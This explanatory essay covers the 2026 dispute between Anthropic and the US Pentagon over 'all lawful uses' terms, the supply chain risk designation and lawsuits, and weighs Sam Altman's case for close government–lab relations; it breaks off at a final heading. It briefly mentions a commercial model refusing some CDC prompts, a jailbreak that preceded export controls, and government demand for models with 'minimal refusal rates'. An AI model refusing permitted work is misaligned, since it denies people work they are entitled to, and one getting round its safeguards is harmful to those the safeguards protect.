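# How relations between governments and AI companies shape the industry's safety commitments

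## What do governments and AI companies need from each other?

AI developers, or labs, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments buy, test and regulate these models, and can restrict or punish the companies that make them. The developers have made safety promises about which uses of a model they forbid, which technical controls they build around it, and how they will test it before release. The law requires only some of these promises, so a government that pays or frightens a developer may change what the developer is willing to promise.

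In February 2026, a contract dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) ended with President Trump ordering every federal agency to stop using the company's products. During the dispute, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a good relationship between government and developers was "critical over the next couple of years". Judging that argument requires knowing what each side has that the other wants, and which of the companies' safety promises a government can influence.

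The Pentagon is the customer at the centre of the dispute. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small unit of the Commerce Department, evaluates new models. In 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government, and the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* estimates that its budget is about eight times CAISSI's. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, enforces the AI Act, which puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models.

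### Four roles of government

As a customer, a government wants capability that industry already has. When the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to four labs, it described a "commercial-first" approach of buying the best models on sale and adapting them for military, intelligence and office work. The Pentagon has not published a full list of uses, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes Anthropic's own list, which includes intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

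Governments also want to be free to use the AI they buy. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed that every Pentagon contract for AI services include what is now called an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows. The argument for the clause is that the military is responsible for its operations, and a supplier that can rule out lawful uses holds, in Hegseth's words, "veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. Both the instruction and the quotation appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the two lawsuits Anthropic brought over the dispute.

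Money explains only part of a developer's interest in government contracts. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement had a ceiling of $200 million over two years. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) compares that with the company's annualised revenue, which was $14 billion in February 2026 and passed $47 billion in May. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full amount, one year's share would have been about 0.7 percent of the February figure and 0.2 percent of the May one. When Anthropic announced the award, it said it looked forward to building prototypes tuned on Pentagon data and to exchanging performance data and operational feedback. Selling to the government also helps a lab win business from the many government suppliers that need to know the government will accept a product built on the lab's model.

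As a regulator, a government wants to limit the dangers of a technology without driving off the companies that lead in it, and developers want rules they can plan around. The US government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. An executive order of June 2026 told officials to set up a voluntary framework for evaluating the most advanced models. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the Associated Press reports that his administration has not said how it will monitor them. Developers therefore have little information about what the government will expect of them next year.

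The needs of governments and AI companies complement each other best in testing. Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser under President Biden, argues in CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026) that the labs lack classified threat intelligence and a grasp of military principles such as proportionality, while the government lacks the expertise to understand how models fail, for instance by changing their answers to please the user. One way they could exchange this knowledge is through pre-release review, in which a government body tests a new model before the public can use it. In the United States this review is voluntary, and CAISI does its share of the work on $10 million a year. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

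Governments also hold powers to compel. Two procurement statutes, Section 3252 and Section 4713, allow a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its own work and its contractors' work. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct private companies to supply what national defence requires. Export controls let the Commerce Department decide which foreigners may have access to a model. A government wants such powers for cases where bargaining is too slow or the supplier is hostile. In 2010, Congress passed what became Section 3252 out of concern that a globalised technology industry had left Pentagon systems open to attack. A developer wants the government to use these powers only in such cases, and to give the developer a hearing first.

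The US government used or threatened to use all of these powers against Anthropic within four months. The Pentagon threatened the company with the Defense Production Act in February 2026, then designated it under both procurement statutes. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all foreign nationals. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. It restored them after the department lifted the order 18 days later.

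Some departments hold more than one of these roles. The Pentagon was both Anthropic's customer and the body that designated it. The Commerce Department houses CAISI and issues export controls, so a lab that lets the centre test an unreleased model is showing it to the department that can restrict its sale. Developers therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with officials, and some reason to be careful about what they show them.

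### How a US agency buys a model

Anthropic's July 2025 agreement is a typical example. The Pentagon's CDAO announced it on 14 July together with awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with the same $200 million ceiling. (The office has since been renamed the Super Intelligence Office, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).) The ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend under each agreement, but it doesn't have to spend that much. Anthropic's agreement was a two-year prototype "other transaction agreement", which lets the Pentagon commission prototypes without following most of the ordinary procurement rules.

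Other agencies can buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, which runs long-term government-wide contracts and a shared site for AI tools, USAi.gov. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed with the GSA to supply its model, Claude, to all three branches of government. Public records include little of this buying. The Congressional Research Service found only one contract with Anthropic in the federal spending database, a State Department award of $18,960, probably in part because agencies often use Claude through another company's product.

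Classified work needs security approvals as well. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025, the government also authorised Claude for its most sensitive unclassified workloads. Claude runs on systems that other companies or the Pentagon operate. Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, has integrated Claude into its customers' work on classified networks. Amazon Web Services provides the infrastructure for Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers.

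After delivery, the developer has very little control over a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. To change the model's behaviour, the company must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before they approve it for operations. These findings rest largely on Anthropic's own declarations, but the government did not rebut them. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. drew a different conclusion about the risk. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates.

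Claude comes with a usage policy, a list of things the customer agrees not to do with the model. The companies whose platforms provide Claude to the Pentagon had accepted a looser version than ordinary business customers get. As of January 2026, this version allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The California court calls the policy "a purely contractual limit". If someone at the Pentagon broke it, Anthropic would have no technical means of stopping them and no direct way of finding out.

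Some products that defence contractors sell to the government contain Claude or were made with its help, and the Pentagon embeds commercial models in its own data platforms, such as the Maven Smart System. A decision to exclude one lab therefore affects companies that had no part in the dispute over surveillance or weapons. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors and subcontractors relying on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disrupted operations unless Anthropic gets the remaining designation overturned. A lab in a dispute with the Pentagon can stand to lose far more business than the Pentagon's own contract.

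### Four kinds of safety commitment

A safety commitment is a developer's public or contractual promise about how it builds, tests and releases its models, or how customers may use them. A buyer can influence some kinds of commitment much more than others.

**Use restrictions** are contract terms that forbid customers certain uses, so a buyer can bargain over them directly. The current example is Anthropic's bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which are also red lines, meaning restrictions that a developer says it will not give up in negotiation. Anthropic says that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, so better models could remove that objection. They would not remove its objection to mass surveillance of Americans, which it says violates fundamental rights.

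Most use restrictions are less firm. In October 2025 Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic planned to let customers such as the Pentagon use Claude Gov for cyber operations, and by January the Pentagon's terms allowed it. When the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction, the company agreed to drop most. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lists what the company weighs before it loosens terms for a government body: whether the model suits the task, the agency's legal powers, the safeguards against misuse, the degree of democratic oversight, and the agency's "willingness to engage in ongoing dialogue with Anthropic". So by the company's own account, a good working relationship is one of the grounds for relaxing a safety commitment, which complicates the view that good relations protect such commitments.

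**Technical safeguards** are the controls on a deployed model, together called its safety stack. They consist of refusals that the developer trains into the model, classifiers that detect harmful requests, and monitoring. A buyer can bargain over these too if the developer is willing to make a separate version, such as Claude Gov. Anthropic advertises that its Claude Gov models "refuse less" when they handle classified material. The monitor on Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read, whereas the commercial safeguards can sometimes intervene while a user is working. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, did not have a tailored version in 2025. The commercial model it was using refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners worked out a fix.

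**Development promises** cover what a company does before it has anything to sell: which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what test result triggers stricter protection, and under what conditions it would pause. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels and ties stricter protections to the higher ones. A procurement officer can't remove such a promise from a contract, because the developer makes it about a model as a whole and keeps or breaks it for all customers at once. Governments can put pressure on these promises only through the company's finances, its fear of losing ground to a more accommodating rival, or its fear of the coercive powers.

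A company's promises about how it develops AI can still limit what it can offer governments in negotiations. Anthropic says that its published exceptions for governments apply only to models at AI Safety Level 2, one of the lower levels on its scale. Read literally, this would leave fewer exceptions available as models grow more capable. It's unclear how much this limited the Pentagon, whose terms on cyber operations were already broader than the published exceptions.

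**Openness to outside testers** is a promise to let people beyond the company examine a model, ideally before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to evaluations by the US centre, according to NIST, the standards institute that houses it. The centre also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives, so a government can bargain over testing, but it does so as a tester, through a different department from the one that buys models. The Pentagon can insist on trying out the models it will run itself, as it does with each new Claude, but those trials don't give outsiders access to the version everyone else will use. To widen that access, the Pentagon would have to make it a condition of purchase or put the same indirect pressure on the company that it might use against a development promise.

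## How did the Pentagon and Anthropic fall out?

The dispute began over use restrictions that the Pentagon had worked under for about six months. US defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. Claude Gov had a looser usage policy, but it still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare from the start. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Pentagon did not appear to object to these terms at the time or to consider Anthropic a security risk.

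### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In September 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington lawsuit, the Pentagon insisted for the first time during these talks that it be free to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and it wanted the same freedom for its contractors and subcontractors.

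Later in the year, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the Pentagon widened its demand, asking that the clause cover every current and future deployment of Claude, and sent draft contract language. If the two sides had failed to agree only about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon could have left Claude off that platform, but now a failure to agree would also affect the models already running on its classified systems.

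Anthropic says that it "substantially agreed" to the demand for "all lawful uses", with two exceptions. This would have gone much further than the looser terms it had already set for Claude Gov. Its standard policy forbids customers to design weapons, exploit cyber vulnerabilities or watch people without their consent, and whatever remained of those bans would no longer have applied to the Pentagon. Anthropic has not listed the restrictions it offered to give up, so it's hard to say how large the concession was, but the government doesn't dispute that the company agreed to drop most of them.

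Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also told the Pentagon more than once that if it preferred another supplier, Anthropic would help with an orderly handover.

### What Anthropic refused, and why

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, set out both exceptions and the reason for each.

Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, though it supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work. Amodei's main reason is that the law has fallen behind the technology. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful model could automatically combine them into a full picture of each person's life, for the whole population. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect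 more information about Americans than the user intended and so break the law by accident.

Amodei accepts that some of this surveillance may be legal today. A promise by the Pentagon to obey the law therefore could not settle the matter, because an "all lawful uses" clause would permit the surveillance that worried him.

Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human involved. He calls partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy", and thinks fully autonomous ones may prove necessary too. But he objects to using current models in them because the models are too unreliable and the necessary guardrails don't exist yet. Anthropic had never trained or tested Claude for this use, and a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. Amodei says that he offered to work with the Pentagon to make the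 systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon did not accept.

### Why the Pentagon would not accept two exceptions

Amodei negotiated with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The two men exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 until 4 March 2026. On 9 January, Hegseth issued the memorandum that made the "any lawful use" clause standard and gave the procurement office 180 days to add it to the Pentagon's AI contracts. One subsection was titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". After that, Michael could not accept Anthropic's exceptions without departing from a department-wide rule.

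The Pentagon's main argument is that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI. Congress writes the laws that bind the military, and the president commands it. Voters can remove the president but not the executives of a software company. Michael therefore called it "not democratic" for Anthropic to limit military use of Claude, and in a memorandum of 2 March he objected to terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns. If the Pentagon had accepted one company's exceptions, it would have had little basis for refusing the next company's, and might have ended up with different permitted missions for each model it bought.

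The Pentagon also argued that commanders have to be able to rely on a tool once an operation has begun. Terms such as "mass surveillance" need interpreting, and an officer in the middle of a mission can't wait for lawyers to do it. As an example, Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get permission for an exception to a red line. In his memorandum, he described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

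Anthropic denies that it asked for such a role and says Amodei knew of no military operation that the restrictions had obstructed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought control over operations beyond the usage policy. Anthropic and the Pentagon may be describing the same conversation. The court understood Michael to be referring to Anthropic's offer to permit exceptions to its policy. Anthropic could have meant the phone call as a way to relax a red line in an emergency, while the Pentagon took it to mean that it would need a supplier's permission during a war. In that case, both accounts would be honest, and the Pentagon's worry about delay would still be reasonable.

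Michael also warned of sabotage in his memorandum, writing that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which Anthropic might disable or alter during operations. According to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026), the Pentagon's lawyers told the court in March that Anthropic's attempt to restrict military use of Claude had made the company untrustworthy, and that it could in theory change the model through an update. This is the weakest of the Pentagon's reasons, because Anthropic has no access to a deployed model, and by August the government had backed away from claiming that it did. The Pentagon's arguments about authority and reliability do not depend on Anthropic being hostile.

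### The Maduro raid and the argument in the press

In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid in which the military reportedly used Claude. Michael later told the court that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had questioned the use of Anthropic's technology in an operation when speaking to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational support software. Court papers don't name the operation, but it was probably the Maduro raid, because Anthropic's complaint cites a Fox News report of 16 February headlined "Maduro raid questions trigger Pentagon review" of the company.

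The two sides agree that the use was permitted. Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms "clearly" allowed it, and Amodei told the Pentagon, before the blacklisting, that the company had no objection. They disagree about what the executive's comment meant. Michael saw it as further evidence of a "hostile posture", made worse by coming "during a time of active military operations". Amodei says that Anthropic has never objected to a particular military operation. The California court could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the job, the legality of the operation, its morality or something else. Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use.

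A question from a supplier is weak evidence that the supplier will obstruct the next mission. The Pentagon's alarm is still understandable, because Anthropic was also asking to keep two restrictions whose boundaries someone would have to interpret.

By then both sides were also arguing in public, and each blamed the other for it. Michael wrote that Anthropic had exploited the private talks for public relations and had behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic says the Pentagon responded to its attempts at compromise with "public castigation", and that officials called Amodei a "liar" with a "God-complex".

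There is evidence for both complaints. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and on 12 February he gave the New York Times an interview on the same subject. Hegseth said publicly that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, both Amodei and Michael complained about the "noise". But Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, told the court that the private talks "remained cordial and amicable" through 27 February, and Michael did not contradict her.

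In mid-February an unnamed Pentagon source told Axios that the department was close to cutting ties with Anthropic and designating it a supply chain risk. The designation would go further than the earlier threat, which was only that the Pentagon would buy from someone else. The source said that disentangling Claude from the Pentagon's work would be very painful, and that officials would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand like this". Anthropic says this was the first time anyone in government had raised a supply chain concern about it.

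### The ultimatum and the refusal

On 24 February Amodei and Heck met Hegseth in Washington. According to Heck's account, which is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

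When Hegseth set his deadline, the Pentagon could not easily replace Claude, which was reportedly the only one of the most advanced models on its classified systems. One official told Axios that "we need them and we need them now". This dependence gave the department a reason to negotiate, but it also made the restrictions more worrying to officials, because they had no equivalent model to switch to if the two sides disagreed about a mission.

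Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede" to the request. He pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. He acknowledged that the Pentagon was entitled to choose its suppliers, and promised to keep the models available "for as long as required" on the terms Anthropic had proposed.

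At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during those six months.

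Hegseth posted his own order on X at 5:14 p.m. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have forced a defence contractor to give up a customer service chatbot that ran on Claude. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

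### From the notices to the lawsuits

The two sides kept negotiating after the posts. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." He added that he was running out of time. Anthropic received the formal notices at 8:48 p.m. that day, in two letters from Hegseth dated 3 March. One made the designation under Section 3252 and the other under Section 4713, and neither included supporting facts.

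Hegseth had already signed the designation when Michael wrote that a deal was near. Michael had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in his memorandum two days earlier. The California court found these statements difficult to reconcile. If Michael believed that Anthropic might sabotage its own models, changing the contract's wording would not have removed the danger. The email makes more sense if the Pentagon was using the designation as a bargaining tool, or if Michael hoped that a deal would make it unnecessary.

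On the same day, The Information, a technology news site, published an internal memo in which Amodei harshly criticised the Pentagon and OpenAI. The government later cited the memo in court. It can't have been a reason for the designation, because nothing suggests officials had seen it when Hegseth signed on 3 March. It may have made a last-minute settlement harder, though no evidence shows that it did.

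The letters were narrower than Hegseth's post. The Section 3252 letter covered Anthropic's products only in the Pentagon's national security systems. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's view that the formal designation applied to work on defence contracts and did not affect contractors' other business with the company. But Hegseth did not withdraw his post, so contractors had two conflicting accounts of what they had to do.

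Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. In California, it challenged the president's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation. It challenged the Section 4713 designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, because only that court can review it. Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for its views on AI safety, without a hearing or legal authority. It did not ask either court to make the Pentagon buy Claude. The two courts later reached opposite conclusions about the designations before them.

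### What the break changed

Civilian agencies acted first. On 27 February the GSA removed Claude from USAi.gov and ended its agreement with Anthropic, and the federal personnel office blocked access to Claude. Over the following week the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others cut off their staff's access. The agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. Most of these agencies had no part in the dispute over surveillance or weapons.

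The process was slower at the Pentagon. Its chief information officer sent a memorandum telling every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks within 180 days, and to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts. The California court dates the memorandum to 5 March and Anthropic dates it to 6 March, so the deadline falls at the start of September. The Pentagon also cancelled its July 2025 agreement with the company.

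Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude. Within hours of the two orders, the United States launched air strikes on Iran, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Anthropic's tools in them. Fortune reported on 9 March that the military was still using Claude to help process intelligence and targeting data in the war. Anthropic also kept its security clearances.

Anthropic argues that nobody who truly feared sabotage would have left the model in use for another six months. Hegseth said the period was for "a seamless transition", and a military at war does have good reason not to drop a tool overnight. Both points can be right. Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model, so it was reasonably safe for the Pentagon to keep using the version it had, but there was also little immediate danger for the designation to prevent. The six months fit much better with the Pentagon wanting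 a different supplier than with it fearing an imminent attack from Anthropic.

The effects on Anthropic's business with private companies came quickly but were harder to measure. Dozens of companies contacted Anthropic to ask what the orders meant for them, and some asked whether they could end their contracts. One federal contractor, for which Anthropic had built custom applications, said it might suspend the work or remove Claude from products already in use. By 9 March, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars in near-term business was at risk.

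## Why is a good relationship said to be critical, and does the argument hold?

On 28 February 2026, the day after OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon, Sam Altman answered questions from the public on X. Asked why OpenAI had rushed to sign, he said it wanted to de-escalate the fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic. He added that a good relationship between the government and AI developers was "critical over the next couple of years". Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* reproduces his answers at length. OpenAI made the same argument in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), writing that a good future would require "real and deep collaboration" between the government and the labs.

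Altman was defending an unpopular decision, so he had a reason to present the deal as a public service. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, reports that Altman had backed Anthropic's position earlier that week, that many OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal, and that critics were urging ChatGPT users to switch to Claude. The contract was too small to explain much of the decision, since OpenAI valued it at a few million dollars, against annual revenue of more than $20 billion.

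Altman's belief in working closely with government predates the dispute. In September 2024 he told Oprah Winfrey that he spoke to someone in government every few days, according to Business Insider. His view of how much power the government should have over his company has changed more. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) recounts that he endorsed licensing for some AI models in 2023, then told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By September 2026 he was praising a voluntary government review of OpenAI's next model.

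### The argument step by step

Altman never set out the whole argument in one place, but his answers and OpenAI's statement imply something like this:

1. Advanced AI will soon matter greatly to national security.
2. Developers have the technical knowledge, while governments have the legal authority and the secret intelligence.
3. Neither can manage the dangers alone.
4. Hostility stops them from sharing what they know, and it tempts governments to use coercion.
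5. Good relations between them are therefore critical now.

Two people with different interests have made similar arguments. Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, uses her CNAS essay to call for a "deep technical and operational partnership" in which labs teach the military what their models can and cannot do. She bases this on her time at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, where she became the first chief risk officer shortly after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents about its surveillance. The leaks damaged the agency's relationship with the technology industry, and repairing it took years.

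Dario Amodei argued for working with the military in the same statement in which he refused the Pentagon's terms. He wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies, and said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In an essay the month before, which The Decoder summarises, he argued that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

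Neuberger thinks Anthropic overreached by asking for restrictions beyond the law, while Amodei thinks it had to ask for them. Because they disagree about who was right in February, their agreement that the two sides need each other is stronger evidence than Altman's word alone.

### How well the premises hold up

In January 2026, the claim about national security was mostly a forecast. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote that month that AI might be more capable than everyone within one or two years, and asked readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. People who sell AI have an interest in describing it as momentous. Better evidence came in the spring from Anthropic's Mythos model, which was skilled at finding weaknesses in software. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the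 Pentagon official who had negotiated against Amodei, told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment". His statement is hard to dismiss as marketing because he was the company's opponent.

The evidence is strongest for cyber operations, but even there some observers are less convinced. Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, heard from people in the industry that Mythos was good and useful but "not magical". The evidence also does not show why the next couple of years should be especially important. If models keep improving, the relationship will matter at least as much afterwards. Altman may have meant that habits formed now will be hard to change later, which is plausible but needs a separate argument.

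The Pentagon's own contracts support the claim that it needs the developers' knowledge. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept, a news site, obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The papers show that the Pentagon expected the companies to influence how it used the prototypes, which it would not need if it only wanted a finished product.

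Knowledge and authority do not divide quite as neatly as the argument suggests, because government testing bodies have their own technical staff and "the government" is not a single authority. In a television interview on 28 February, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, Amodei said that Congress should set the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in the long run, and that Anthropic had to "draw a line in the sand" until it did. A lab can get on badly with the Pentagon and still want Congress to have more control over AI, or get on well with the Pentagon while Congress knows very little about their work together.

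Amodei's January essay contains the fullest case that neither side can manage the dangers alone. As Quartz summarises it, companies are caught in a commercial race, and governments are tempted by growth and military advantage. This supports the third premise but makes the conclusion harder to reach, because a company that wants revenue and a government that wants military advantage can have a good relationship while both neglect safety. Amodei also lists "public-private trust", voluntary standards and corporate ethics among the things too fragile to rely on.

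By June, Amodei was asking for binding rules. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that qualified third parties test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but the law would have to protect developers against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", so that the system would work even when officials dislike a company.

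Hostility probably made coercion more likely. In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael complained of Anthropic's behaviour in the press, and the California judge, Rita Lin, found that the Pentagon had acted out of a "desire to make a public example" of the company. But the underlying disagreement was about contract terms and began months before the insults. The government can also turn to coercion for other reasons. According to Masnick, the export controls on Anthropic's models in June followed a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had reported to the government. The government might have phoned a friendlier company instead of issuing an order, but there is no way to know.

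There is less evidence that hostility stops cooperation. On 5 March, the day after Anthropic received the formal notices, Amodei offered in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) to keep supplying the military at "nominal cost", with continuing help from the company's engineers. The military went on using Claude in the war with Iran. The clearest example of lost cooperation is the joint work on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon turned down. By Amodei's account, the obstacle was again the terms, because officials would develop prototypes in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) only if they could do whatever they wanted from the outset.

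Breaks of this kind can also lead to better cooperation later. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Neuberger recalls that the Pentagon then went on a "listening tour" of the industry, which built trust and led to the Pentagon's first set of principles for responsible AI. She wants a permanent version of that tour.

### What "good" could mean

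Altman's conclusion depends heavily on what "good" means. It could mean **cordial**, where the people involved are polite, meet often and do not attack each other in public. It could mean **deferential**, where the company accepts what the government asks for. Or it could mean **reliable under disagreement**, where each side keeps its agreements, warns the other before it acts, continues to share safety information, and confines its response to the matter in dispute.

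All three meanings appear in Altman's answers. He was asking for cordiality when he called for empathy with officials who hear from the industry that AI will be the "high order bit" (the most important factor) in geopolitical conflict, and then hear "we won't help you, and we think you are kind of evil". He was deferential when he said OpenAI would not switch off its model over a lawful military decision it disagreed with, since "we trust their authority". He also said OpenAI would switch it off if the Pentagon broke the rules, which lets both sides know in advance what would end the arrangement.

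Cordial relations help because people who trust each other can correct a misunderstanding quickly. But they give little protection. By Anthropic's undisputed account, the private talks stayed cordial until the day of the blacklisting.

Neuberger makes the best case for deference. Like the Pentagon, she wants the law to set the limits, but she also offers companies an alternative to refusing. If they find the law inadequate, they can explain the technology to Congress and argue for changes. Amodei wrote on 5 March that no private company should take part in operational decisions, and that his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. He and Neuberger therefore agree that the military should run its own operations, but disagree about whether a company may refuse to sell its product for a lawful purpose.

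However, a partnership meant to share the labs' knowledge needs labs that are willing to give bad news. A lab whose standing depends on agreeing with officials has a reason to keep quiet when a model is not ready for a task. It may also have less opportunity to object by training the model to refuse. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the contract papers show the Pentagon wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates". There are good reasons to want this, since an ordinary commercial model may refuse to discuss weapons with people whose job is to study them. But some refusals reflect what the developer knows about the model's dangers, and a customer who wants as few as possible may lose useful warnings.

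Neuberger's essay also gives a reason not to defer too much. She argues that national security officials should ask whether a use of technology is wise as well as lawful, because the law always lags behind the technology. She says it's unclear why the Pentagon wanted the freedom to analyse commercial data on Americans, since finding unknown terrorists inside the country would typically be the FBI's job. Officials are more likely to face such questions if someone can safely disagree with them.

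The premises make a much stronger case for reliability. If AI is vital to national security, the military has to know that a supplier won't withdraw during an operation. If knowledge is split between the two sides, each has to be able to give the other unwelcome information. And if coercion is the danger, both need an agreed way to handle a refusal before anyone invokes emergency powers. In practice, this could mean a notice period before either side ends the contract, a named official who interprets disputed terms, and penalties limited to those in the contract.

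By this standard, both sides fell short in February. Anthropic accepted, in Amodei's words, "98 or 99%" of the uses the Pentagon wanted, and promised an orderly handover. But if Michael's account is right, it also left officers to call the company for an exception in an emergency. The Pentagon gave three days' notice of its ultimatum, then imposed penalties that went far beyond their contract. Amodei said he would have disagreed with, but respected, a decision to simply switch suppliers.

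Altman was worried about OpenAI's position despite its better relations with the government. During the question session, someone asked whether he feared that a later dispute over what was legal could end with OpenAI being labeled a supply chain risk too. He said he did, and that OpenAI would fight if it had to.

Deference to current officials can also lose its value when power changes hands. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and in January they will take over the committees that oversee the Pentagon. A lab that has kept its agreements and can explain them has less to fear from new committee chairs than one that relies mainly on the administration's goodwill.

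### What closeness could cost

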